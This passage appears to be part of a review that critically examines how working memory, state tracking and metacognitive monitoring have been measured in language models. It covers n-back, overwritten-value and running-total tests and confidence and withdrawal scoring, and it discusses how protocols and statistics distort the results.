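These scores are impressive, but two features of the test inflate them. A model could get 67% of the judgements right by always answering "different". And the first ten letters of a 10-back sequence have no letter ten positions earlier to match. The percentages appear to include these opening letters, since they correspond to whole numbers out of the 1,200 letters in 50 sequences (84.75% is 1,017). If Llama got all the opening letters right, then with graded practice it named the correct letter on about 51% of the remaining ones at 10-back, which is still far above chance.

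Practice does not always help. When Hu and Lewis replaced the full worked example with short practice sequences and feedback, Llama's 3-back score fell from .93 to .62. Gemma 2 27B improved slightly on 2-back, from .57 to .61, and did slightly worse on 3-back. Llama's 31-point drop, with n unchanged, is larger than many differences that researchers might want to attribute to memory.

### Misunderstanding or running out of memory

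In the 3-back task, the low-tier models answered like a person who thinks the task is 1-back. Their answers were wrong but consistent from the first letter to the last, whereas a person who had reached the limit of their working memory would miss some matches and guess at others. Hu and Lewis point out that a psychologist who saw these consistent errors would conclude that the participant had misunderstood the instructions, and would not record a memory span.

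GPT-3.5 is a harder case because it was in the middle tier. Hu and Lewis conclude that models in this tier start with the right task and drift away from it, but their detailed evidence comes from Gemma 2 27B, which scored similarly to GPT-3.5. They claim only that poor performance is due "at least in part" to trouble understanding and sticking to the task.

Drifting away from the task could also be considered a working memory failure. Burgoyne and colleagues, who see control of attention as the core of human working memory capacity, might well count keeping hold of the goal as part of the same ability. On that view, Gemma 2 27B does have a working memory limit, but it concerns keeping to an instruction, not how many letters the model can hold. This argument has some force, but it doesn't support the estimate of three letters, because a capacity of three letters and a tendency to copy one's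 own earlier mistakes are different properties that call for different remedies.

Hu and Lewis do not object to the term "working memory" for models. They note that almost any complex task produces intermediate results that have to stay accessible, and that the way a language model looks up earlier text resembles some theories of how people retrieve words when they read. They do reject the inference from a low n-back score to a capacity limit. But their own results include a decline that misunderstanding the task does not seem to explain. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell as n rose, even though in every task from 1-back to 9-back it assigned the correct answers a higher probability than the answers for any other level.

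### The decline that remains

Two years after leading the study of GPT-3.5, Gong examined this remaining decline in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026). The experiments used 15 models from the GPT-2 (2019), Pythia (2023) and Qwen2.5 (2024) families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Each prompt included three solved sequences and always gave the correct answers to earlier letters, so the model could not copy its own mistakes.

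Performance still fell as n increased, with a median d′ of 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Gong also checked which n best fitted each model's answers. It differed from the instructed n in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or above. The same decline appeared when Gong sent instruction-trained Qwen2.5 models one letter per turn, as in the 2024 study. Misunderstanding the task therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models.

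The errors fell mostly on lures, letters that repeat an earlier letter at the wrong distance. In a 2-back task with the letters K, B, M, K, the last K is a lure because the earlier K was three positions back instead of two. At 2-back, the models typically reported a match for 79% of lures that were one position off, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters. People also make more errors on lures. Gong's measurements inside the models suggest that the models usually have the information needed to tell a lure from a match, but that other letters interfere with the decision.

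CogBattery also found a lure effect, but the 54 models often reported matches for ordinary letters too. At 2-back, they did so for .328 of the letters that were neither matches nor lures, compared with .071 for people. Leaving out models that gave nearly the same answer every time only reduced the excess over the human rate from .257 to .238. The nine largest models were no better, with an excess of .351, although their results varied widely.

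Both models and people show the lure effect on this test, but the other errors show that most of the models barely distinguished between letters. People reported matches more often for real matches than for lures, a difference of .367, while the models' difference was .048. Only the three models that reasoned in writing before answering exceeded the human figure. Hou and colleagues therefore warn that a shared lure effect does not establish a shared mechanism.

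The two studies report very different false alarm rates for ordinary letters, 4% in one and 33% in the other. Their procedures probably explain much of the difference. Gong supplied solved examples and correct earlier answers, and used practice sequences to set how strongly each model had to favour "match" before its answer counted as one. CogBattery gave no practice and scored each reply as given. A model that leans towards "match" would make many false alarms in CogBattery, but Gong's threshold would largely correct for this. CogBattery's false alarm rate fairly describes how the models answered under its procedure, but it is not a pure measure of how well they can tell the letters apart.

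Other evidence counts against the 2024 suggestion that the limit comes from the architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers that use information from earlier text. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had shown, as Gong notes, that a two-layer transformer can solve an n-back task that large language models fail. Gong trained small two-layer transformers only on n-back and got similar results. The best of them had a d′ above 6 at every level from 1-back to 6-back, with no decline. Since a tiny transformer can perform almost perfectly, the architecture cannot by itself impose a limit of three on a large one. The limit must depend on what large models learn from ordinary text, or on how they apply it to an unfamiliar task.

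None of these n-back studies covers the strongest closed models of late 2026. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 or earlier, Hu and Lewis's high-tier models and Gong's newest family date from 2024, and CogBattery tested only open-weight models. De Langis and colleagues also ran n-back on their six models from 2024 and described the results as human-like, with scores of 67% to 85% at 3-back against about 75% for people. If their sequences had the same proportion of matches as Gong and colleagues' did, a model that never reported a match would score 67%, and four of the six models barely beat that.

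### Overwritten values

Digit span and n-back are artificial, but a related problem arises whenever a document updates the same piece of information many times. A patient's record may list dozens of blood pressure readings, of which only the last is current. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, built a test around this problem. The model reads a stream of updates and then has to report the latest value in each category. A very short version might be:

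fruit: pear; metal: tin; fruit: plum; metal: zinc; fruit: fig; metal: lead

The right answers are "fig" and "lead". The main experiment had 46 categories, and each received between 3 and 400 values in a shuffled order. Wang and Sun tested models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They finished in May 2025, so the models they tested are now well over a year old.

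Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(updates per category)

The constants a and b differ from model to model. Under this formula, accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubles. If a model loses 8 points going from 10 updates to 20, it loses another 8 going from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly, while most medium-sized models that began with perfect scores were at or near zero by 400 updates. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave an older value from the right category. Under the heaviest loads, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

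Psychologists call this pattern proactive interference, meaning that older material gets in the way of newer material. People with higher working memory capacity resist it better, and Wang and Sun argue that a model's resistance to interference also reflects a working memory capacity. Several of their findings support part of this argument. Across 30 open models, size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not. A model's ability to take in a long text is evidently different from its ability to find the current value in it.

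Misunderstanding the task is also a less likely explanation here than in the n-back studies, because models could correctly state that the answer was the last value in each category and still give the wrong one. When Wang and Sun compared four models with counterparts that reason before answering, only the weakest model's counterpart did better. But the reasoning models often ran out of room to write, so the researchers could test them only up to about 100 updates.

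Wang and Sun also tried to show that the longer text did not cause the errors. They kept the stream the same and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with all 46. This shows that stream length alone does not determine accuracy. But the number of old values in each category also stayed the same, while the number of answers the model had to find and write changed. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of old values from the effect of length as cleanly as the researchers suggest.

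They found a similar decline when they made each value longer by joining several words, and they compare this to people's difficulty in remembering lists of long words. They infer from the similar curves that all these loads draw on a single limited resource. One simpler explanation is that longer values give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each word right and the whole value has to be correct, its chance of getting a ten-word value right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even if no memory store fills up. Every model scored below 40% with ten-word values.

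Wang and Sun also tried to reduce the interference. Telling a model to forget the earlier values in a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and many of the remaining errors were values from just before the instruction. Inserting an invented exchange worked much better. In it, the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave made-up answers, and the user then started a new task with the remaining updates. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

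The old values were still in the text, so the trick did not free any space. It seems to have worked by marking a boundary between old and current material. Wang and Sun compare this to the way people discard outdated information, and suggest building a similar mechanism into models. Researchers usually treat working memory capacity as a fairly stable property of a person. The model's result can still be described as a limited capacity that the boundary protects from overload, but a capacity that changes this much with the layout of the prompt is not stable in the same way.

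The comparison with people is also loose. As outdated items accumulate, the models' accuracy keeps falling, whereas people's recall levels off in the experiments Wang and Sun cite. Those experiments did not ask people to track 46 categories at once, which someone who can hold about four chunks could not do from memory. A person with the text on the page could find the answers by searching for the last entry in each category, but that would test care and patience more than memory.

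Later work found that models also differ from people in the direction of the interference. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models and found that in every one, earlier information disrupted later information more than the reverse. They report that people usually show the opposite pattern. They also found that a model's susceptibility to one kind of interference did not predict its susceptibility to the other, and argue that the two reflect separate mechanisms. This result is hard to reconcile with a single working memory resource. "Resistance to interference from overwritten values" is a clumsier name than "working memory capacity", but it describes what Wang and Sun measured and would be more useful to someone who wants a model to read a long medical record.

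## A running-total test and what its score depends on

Leo has 15 points. He receives 2, loses 2 and then loses 3, so he finishes with 12. In *WMIP*, Hou and colleagues give language models items like this one to see how well they keep track of a changing number. A program writes the items and computes the answers, so the researchers can produce new ones at will, with anything from 3 updates to 100. The right answer is

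final total = s + d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K

where s is the starting value, each d is one update (positive for a gain, negative for a loss) and K is the number of updates. Some items ask for the total partway through instead, or for more than one total.

Hou and colleagues have published three versions of this work since March 2026. They changed the test's name, the models, the items and the outside measure they compared the scores with, so a result from one version may not hold for another.

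### More updates, more errors

For the first version, as Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *WMF-AM*, they tested 20 open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 35 billion parameters. Accuracy fell as the number of updates rose. The second version covered 28 models, seven of which the researchers reached through online services, and the pattern was the same:

| Updates | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
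|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | .62 | .45 | .33 | .30 | .20 | .17 | .10 |

At every length from 5 to 20 updates, at least one model got everything right and at least one got everything wrong.

A model could fail these items because it is bad at addition or at handling long prompts, and Hou and colleagues included controls for both. One-step items, such as "Leo has 15 points and receives 2", test the arithmetic alone. Cancelling items look like the ordinary ones and are just as long, but an equal loss immediately follows each gain, so the answer is the starting value. The researchers concluded from these controls that the main difficulty was keeping track of the running total.

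The cancelling items are a weaker control than they appear, because a model can get them right by repeating the first number. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used a baseline for their own test that does much the same thing: it ignores every update and answers from the initial state. On cancelling items, that baseline would score 100%. Success on them shows that a model can find the starting value in a long prompt, but not that it has followed the updates. (The Leo item has a milder form of the same problem. Its first two updates cancel, so a model only has to work out 15 − 3.)

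Other evidence does support the general finding. In the tests by Rezaee and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral got much worse once the depth of tracking reached two, while Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o held up better at greater depths, especially with written steps. For their second version, Hou and colleagues tried items without arithmetic in three domains and again found that more updates made the items harder.

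In the latest version, 18 models averaged 84.9% on single-step arithmetic and 31.7% on the core items, which have three to seven updates and require a single number as the answer. Scores would drop somewhat even if running totals posed no special difficulty, because errors compound over several steps, as they can over the words of a long value in Wang and Sun's test. A model that got each step right 84.9% of the time, with independent errors, would complete three steps without a mistake 61% of the time and seven steps 32% of the time, averaging about 45% across the range. The models scored lower than this, and differences in ability between them don't explain the gap, since such differences would raise the expected average. Compounding errors therefore probably account for only part of the drop.

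Compounding errors might be enough to explain the low scores on very long items. In the latest version, no model scored above 10% on items with 50 or more updates, but even a model that got 95% of steps right would complete 50 steps without an error only 8% of the time. In the second version, the best model scored 70% at 50 updates. This difference doesn't show that models got worse, because the researchers changed both the models and the items between versions.

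### One model at 0% and at 100%

The 31.7% score depends heavily on the response protocol. When Hou and colleagues raised the output limit and told the models to write out their steps and put the answer on the last line, average accuracy on the core items rose to 88.0%. Most of the gain came from the new instructions rather than the larger limit.

The most extreme case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which got 0 of 60 items right under the strict protocol. It got all 60 right when the researchers raised the limit to 512 tokens and also scored the last whole number in the reply, but neither change was enough alone.

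The scoring rule and the limit on reply length could both affect the score. Suppose a model answers the Leo item with "15 + 2 = 17, 17 − 2 = 15, 15 − 3 = 12". Scoring the first number gives 15, which is wrong, while scoring the last gives 12, which is correct. But if the limit cuts the reply off after "17", scoring the last number also gives a wrong answer.

Sonnet 4.5 can clearly solve these items. A score of zero is still useful to someone whose software accepts only a bare number, because the model would fail in that software. But the score is almost no evidence of how many updates the model can follow. The zero also lowers the group's average, which rises by 5.6 percentage points when one of 18 models goes from 0% to 100%.

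The previous model in the series, Claude Sonnet 4, had a perfect score on three to seven updates in the second version. Comparing the two results without checking the protocols would give the misleading impression that Anthropic's models had gone from perfect scores to very low ones in one generation.

Writing out the steps changes the task as well as the score, because once a model has written down a total, the next step is another one-step sum. Models averaged higher with written steps (88.0%) than on single steps (84.9%), even though every core item takes at least three steps. To get 88% of five-step items right, a model has to get about 97% of the individual steps right. The single-step score therefore probably understates how well these models can add and subtract, and some of the single-step errors may be errors of format.

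The wording of the prompt can also change which models come out ahead. For the second version, Hou and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, usually written τ (tau):

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If two tests rank all the models identically, τ is 1, and if the rankings are unrelated, it is about 0. Across five rewordings of the prompt, the average τ was .54. Ignoring ties, switching from one wording to another therefore reversed the order of about 23% of model pairs on average. Two of the wordings agreed much more closely (τ = .888), so some changes in wording affected the ranking far more than others. When the researchers asked for written steps, 20 of the 28 models scored at least .90, so those 20 differed little in score.

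### What else the score predicts

A psychologist would want to know whether the score predicts performance on other tasks that require the same ability. In the first two versions, Hou and colleagues compared the score with performance on their own agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools. The ten tasks in the second version included tracking three bank balances through five transfers and finding the best-rated headphones under $80. In the latest version, they compared the score with results from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how accurately models call software tools.

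| Version | Models | Outside measure | Correlation with the running-total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | The researchers' own agent tasks | .612 |
| Second | 28 | The researchers' own agent tasks | .595 |
| Latest | 18 | Public tool-use leaderboard | .449 |

A correlation of .612 is substantial. It means that the running-total test and the agent tasks put about 81% of pairs of models in the same order, again ignoring ties. The .449 in the latest version neither replicates nor refutes this result, because the researchers had changed the models, the items and the outside measure. A replication would need to use the same items and agent tasks with new models.

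The second version also gives reason to doubt that the relation has much to do with state tracking. Hou and colleagues had sorted the ten agent tasks in advance into three that require state tracking and seven that do not. The running-total score correlated at .360 with the first group and .627 with the second, the reverse of what one would expect if the test measured state tracking. This result doesn't support the test, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because a score based on only three tasks is crude, which probably lowered the first correlation.

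General ability is the obvious alternative explanation. Among the 17 models for which several predictors could be compared, agent scores had a correlation of .689 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, .607 with running totals, and .589 with a set of school maths problems. The running-total test is a useful quick substitute for MMLU because it needs only 60 questions per model instead of about 14,000. But it worked best for separating weak models from strong ones. Among the 14 models that completed at least 70% of the agent tasks, its correlation with agent scores fell to .293, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

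Some models were also large exceptions. DeepSeek-R1 had a perfect running-total score but completed only half the agent tasks, while Gemma 2 9B scored .356 on running totals and completed nine out of ten.

Hou and colleagues tried another measure that is closer to the idea of a memory span. They fitted a curve to each model's scores:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(α(K − K_crit)))

Here a is the model's accuracy on easy items, α sets how steeply accuracy falls, and K_crit is the number of updates at which accuracy has dropped to half of a. Like a digit span, K_crit is a single number marking where performance breaks down. It was 4.9 for GPT-4o and 55.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. However, the curve fitted well for only half of the 28 models. K_crit also had no significant relation to the agent scores (.171). The researchers suggest this may be because the agent tasks had at most about ten steps and so rarely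 pushed a model to its limit.

The leaderboard in the latest version is a better outside measure in one respect, because Hou and colleagues did not create it. Running-total scores correlated with the leaderboard at .449, and plain arithmetic scores correlated with it at .716.

If state tracking linked the running-total test to tool use, we would expect the core items to predict tool use better than the arithmetic they contain. The estimated difference was −.267, in favour of arithmetic, with an interval from −.661 to .094. That interval allows for plain arithmetic being a much better predictor, the two being equally good, or running totals being slightly better. The result therefore gives no grounds for attributing the correlation to state tracking. Running totals might still add information beyond arithmetic, but showing that would require a different analysis and preferably many more than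 18 models.

### Memory updating in people

In the first version, Hou and colleagues called their test a complex span task, but it more closely resembles a memory updating task, which psychologists usually put in a different category. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2016) gave students in Taiwan a memory updating task. Three to five frames appeared on a screen, each showing a digit for one second. Then an operation such as "+1" or "−4" appeared in one frame, and the participant had 1.3 seconds to work out the result and remember it in place of the old digit. After two to six operations, the participant entered the current number for every frame.

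In operation span, the sums have nothing to do with the letters the person is trying to remember. In *Dissociating retention and access in working memory*, Oberauer, Demmrich and colleagues distinguish retaining information from accessing it. They argue that holding irrelevant material in memory does not impair a mental process that needs nothing from memory. In an updating task, however, every sum needs the remembered number, and the result replaces it. Han and colleagues draw a similar contrast with their own letter task, which they based on reading span and which requires people to add to what they remember, not modify it. The Leo item requires modifying what is remembered and has no separate second task.

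This misclassification is less serious for people than it sounds. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, tested 262 people on complex span and updating tasks and concluded that both measure a general working memory capacity. They also cite an earlier study, with three tasks of each kind, in which the factor shared by the complex span tasks correlated almost perfectly with the factor shared by the updating tasks. We can't assume that the same relation holds among language models, so the label still needs to be right.

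The test also only partly resembles memory updating. Leo has a single score, while Han and colleagues' participants tracked at least three numbers at once under time pressure. Most adults could easily track Leo's score. The items with several totals are closer to the human task.

The model can also reread Leo's starting score and every update. Another experiment in the second version shows that it depends on such text. When Hou and colleagues removed all but the latest turn from the conversation during the agent tasks, the models' average completion rate fell by 30 percentage points, and GPT-4o went from completing nine tasks out of ten to completing three. The researchers point out that the disrupted conversation format may have caused some of the drop.

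The running-total test may involve working memory even though its text stays visible. Wilhelm and colleagues describe human tests that keep all the relevant information in view, and whose scores still correlate closely with standard measures of working memory capacity and predict reasoning very well. On their theory, working memory builds and updates temporary links, such as the link between a digit and its frame, and a test can strain this system without hiding anything. Someone who wanted to keep the human label for the running-total test could reasonably argue that the model has to link "Leo" to 15, then to 17, and so on. But the human tests count as working memory tests because their scores correlate with other measures. For the running-total test, the corresponding correlations do not yet distinguish state tracking from arithmetic or general ability.

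Han and colleagues faced a similar problem with people. Among 47 participants, scores on the updating task correlated at .615 with accuracy in mental multiplication, while scores on the letter task correlated at only .178. But the updating task and the multiplication task both involve arithmetic, which could explain the correlation, so they ran a second experiment that included a spatial updating task without numbers. Scores on this task also predicted multiplication accuracy, but only on the harder problems. A similar study of language models would test whether updating items without numbers predict tool use, and whether they still do after controlling for plain arithmetic.

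### From "fidelity" to "inspired"

Hou and colleagues posted the first version on 31 March 2026 and called the test Working Memory Fidelity, which suggests that it measures how accurately a model's memory preserves information. The second version's title began with "WMF-AM", in which AM stands for Active Manipulation, and continued "Probing LLM Working Memory via Depth-Parameterized Cumulative State Tracking". This title named the task but still presented working memory as the thing being tested. The latest title calls the test "A Working-Memory-Inspired Programmable Probe" of cumulative state tracking, which presents working memory as the source of the idea and state tracking as what the models do.

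The old names are still in use. A web page about the project by Hou and colleagues gives the second version's title with the first version's results (20 models and a correlation of .612). A reader of that page could easily attribute the .612 to the study of 28 models, which found .595, or take it as the current result.

*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a related question, has also been renamed and is now called *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. Huang and colleagues asked models to think of a number without revealing it, then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had settled on a number from 1 to 10, its probabilities of answering "yes" to the ten questions should add up to 1. Most of the models answered "no" almost regardless of the number. Huang and colleagues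 suggest that the models were estimating how likely each guess was to be right, which with ten options is one in ten, rather than consulting a stored number. Unlike the Leo item, this test leaves no number in the text for the model to reread, so it has a stronger claim to be about holding something in mind, even though the new title no longer mentions working memory.

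## Tests of whether a model monitors its own answers

A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may still give some sign that its answer is wrong. If it generally assigns lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its right ones, those probabilities contain a correctness signal. The model may also report such a signal, for example by writing that it is 55% sure, or use it, for example by withdrawing the answer or asking for help.

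Researchers use "metacognition" for several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. For example, its probabilities may separate right answers from wrong ones even when its stated confidence is 95% for every answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, accurate confidence reports are evidence of monitoring, and acting on uncertainty is evidence of control.

### Ways of asking

Researchers mostly use five formats. They can also read a model's token probabilities without asking it anything about its answer.

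| Format | What the model does | What a good result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Answers, then gives a number such as 80% | Its reports separate right answers from wrong ones | A habit of giving high numbers can hide a signal |
| Error prediction | Says which of its answers are wrong | The same, in yes-or-no form | Reluctance to admit errors can hide a signal |
| Keep or withdraw | Answers, then keeps or retracts the answer | A signal affects what it does with the answer | Some models keep or withdraw nearly everything |
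| Betting | Answers, then places a high or low bet | A signal affects the bet | Some models prefer one label whatever it stands for |
| Answer, hint or decline | Chooses before answering | A signal is available early enough to affect the choice | The payoffs may make one choice best for almost every question |
| Token probabilities | Only answers | There is a signal | The model may be unable to report it or use it |

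Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call stated confidence "explicit" and confidence inferred from token probabilities "implicit". They compare implicit confidence to the behavior of rats that, in experiments, wait longer for a reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly. The comparison is imperfect because the rat acts on its confidence, whereas a researcher can read a token probability that has no further effect on the model.

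In the largest test of this kind, the model's score on the task is the same whether it keeps or withdraws an answer. Withdrawing an answer is therefore much like reporting low confidence in it.

### Scoring the replies

That test is by Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, and its main measure is the withdrawal difference:

withdrawal difference = P(withdraw given wrong) − P(withdraw given right)

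Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong. If it withdraws 12 of the wrong answers (60%) and 8 of the right ones (10%), its score is the difference, 50 percentage points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores zero.

For graded confidence, researchers often use the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). "Type 2" means that it concerns judgements about answers, not the answers themselves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

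AUROC = P(confidence when right > confidence when wrong) + ½ × P(the two are equal)

If a model gives confidences of 90, 80 and 60 to its three right answers and 70 and 50 to its two wrong ones, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about .83. A model that is equally confident in every answer gets .5.

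AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person's AUROC is a perfect 1, but anyone who took those confidence ratings literally would trust a lot of wrong answers.

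AUROC also tends to be higher on easier tasks. People judge their answers mostly from the same evidence they used to choose them, so when someone finds a task easy, their confidence usually separates their right answers from their wrong ones better too. A difference in AUROC between two models may therefore only mean that one is better at the task.

Psychologists developed meta-d′ to correct for this. It builds on d′, which in the n-back studies measured how well a model told matches from other letters. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge of its own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency:

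M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2.0 but its ratings are only as informative as an ideal judge's would be with a d′ of 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the information behind the answers.

Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers: whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". M-ratios ranged from about .65 to .90, so the models' stated confidence was informative but never ideal. AUROC closely followed d′ across models and tasks, with a rank correlation of .9. In one comparison, DeepSeek had a higher AUROC judging positive and negative texts than Mistral had judging speech and writing, but a lower M-ratio.

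Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent findings that M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance and on a general tendency towards high or low confidence. M-ratio also suits tasks with two possible answers better than open questions.

### Three response profiles

Cacioli's battery has 524 items in six groups, which cover learning made-up words, judging factual claims, social reasoning, attention, comparing numbers, and deciding whether to seek help. In the first five groups, the model answers, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli gave the battery to 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and described three profiles.

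Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini series, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong ("blanket confidence"). DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though it got every item right in four of the groups ("blanket withdrawal"). Eight models had an average withdrawal difference of at least 15 points ("selective sensitivity"), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at 39.4 points. The other six models fell between these profiles.

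Moving the thresholds between profiles by five points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models. GLM-5 missed the selective group by 0.4 points. Each model took each item only once, so nobody knows how many would get the same profile a second time.

Some of the most striking numbers also depend on very few errors, because strong models make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal difference was 93.0 points on comparing numbers, but it got 97.7% of the 88 items right, so it made only two mistakes. The published figures are consistent with it withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of its 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, the difference would have been 43 points, and its average across the five groups would have dropped by about ten points, moving it from first place to fourth.

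Selective models could also be confidently wrong. On six trick items in the learning group, 17 of the 20 models got every item wrong, yet kept every answer and bet on every one. Those 17 must have included at least six of the eight selective models.

Cacioli also concludes that the rankings for accuracy and for monitoring are largely inverted, but the correlation between accuracy and the average withdrawal difference was slightly positive (.16), which suggests that the two are roughly unrelated. To support the claim of inversion, Cacioli cites a companion study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in each answer. The ranking did reverse completely in that study, but it included only four models, and two unrelated rankings of four models would be exact opposites by chance one time in 24.

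### What "always keep" could mean

Cacioli describes blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control, meaning that the model has information about which answers are wrong but doesn't act on it. But a model without that information would also keep every answer. The keep-or-withdraw format can provide evidence of monitoring only if a model withdraws answers selectively, and these models don't.

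Keeping every answer could even be good control. Withdrawing an answer earned nothing, so a model with more than 50% confidence in every answer had no obvious reason to withdraw any. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, made only about 14 mistakes on the 362 items in the four groups that Cacioli scored for plain accuracy.

To find out whether a model that keeps everything has a signal, researchers need another measure from the same model. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, provide one for Gemini 3 Flash. They asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answer to each. They then calculated a version of d′ from the replies:

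type-2 d′ = z(P(yes given right)) − z(P(yes given wrong))

This corrects for a general tendency to say "yes" but, unlike meta-d′, not for the difficulty of the questions. The two middle columns below are calculated from other rates that Park and colleagues report.

| Model | Accuracy | Said "yes" when right | Said "yes" when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
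| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini 3 Flash answered "yes" 96% of the time, which would count as blanket confidence by Cacioli's rule. But its few "no" answers fell disproportionately on questions it got wrong, so there was some signal behind the nearly constant answer. This modestly supports Cacioli's reading for one of the five models, although the trivia questions differed greatly from the battery's items.

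The table also shows how much the withdrawal difference depends on response style. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same type-2 d′, but if we count "no" as a withdrawal, their withdrawal differences are about 18 and 32 points, because Claude said "no" much more readily. A model can therefore cross a 15-point threshold by expressing doubt more readily, without getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

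The percentage of "yes" or "no" replies that match the model's actual performance is an even worse measure. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the three models, at 90.7%, but it would have scored 92.7% by always saying "yes".

A similar problem arises when a model can answer, ask for a hint or decline. In Cacioli's version, a right answer earns full credit, a right answer after a hint earns half, and declining earns a quarter. Because taking a hint limits the credit to half, a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly on 98.6% of the items. Cacioli describes them as monitoring their answers afterwards but not regulating their choices beforehand. But answering directly almost every time may have been the best policy, since Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit and one of the sample questions is about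 the chemical formula for water. A version with harder questions, or a larger reward for declining, would be a better test.

### What models say and what their probabilities show

CogBattery includes a set of French general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers, followed by a confidence rating. Hou and colleagues found that the models were less accurate than people (65.9% against 72.2%) but more confident (85.9% against 79.3%). Their confidence was also less informative about whether an answer was correct, with an average AUROC of .573, barely better than chance, compared with .714 for people. Of the 54 models, 47 fell below the human figure.

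Token probabilities predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. Hou and colleagues reran the 51 models that answered directly and compared the probabilities of the two options. In the 41 models with enough usable data, the average AUROC was .763, compared with .569 for the same models' stated confidence. With a looser data requirement, which included 48 models, it was .705, close to the human figure. Hou and colleagues conclude that the models have a signal of whether their answers are correct, and that the weakness is in how they report it verbally.

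This conclusion is reasonable, but "about as well as people" compares the models' token probabilities with people's reports. Nobody can read a person's equivalent of a token probability, so a like-for-like comparison would use the models' reports too, and the models did worse on those.

The stated confidence also doesn't appear to be a rough version of the token probabilities, since the two were only weakly correlated within a typical model (.16). Steyvers and Peters report that other studies consistently find token-based confidence more informative than stated confidence. They suggest that models' reluctance to express uncertainty may come partly from training on human preferences, because people tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

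Not all language models give poor reports, however. In CogBattery, the AUROC of stated confidence rose by about .12 for each tenfold increase in model size, and the nine largest models averaged only .026 below people, with a wide margin of error. The three models that Servajean and Servajean tested, including GPT-5, also gave informative ratings. Steyvers and Peters cite a study in which models and people were similarly overconfident and gave similarly informative ratings.

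Yes-or-no reports can miss a signal that a graded report would reveal. In the first version of their running-total work, *Beyond Completion*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a small pilot in which eight models could flag answers they were unsure about. The models got 23% to 40% of the questions wrong, and seven of the eight flagged none of their errors. The eighth, Gemma 2 27B, appears to have flagged one of nine errors in one set of questions and none in the other.

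A model that was 60% sure of a wrong answer and 90% sure of a right one might flag neither, so this result may not show a total failure of monitoring. Hou and colleagues accept that asking models to rate their confidence, or to rank their answers from most to least certain, might reveal partial ability. In a separate pilot, they asked seven models which of 20 answers were wrong, and four showed some differences in how well they predicted their errors.

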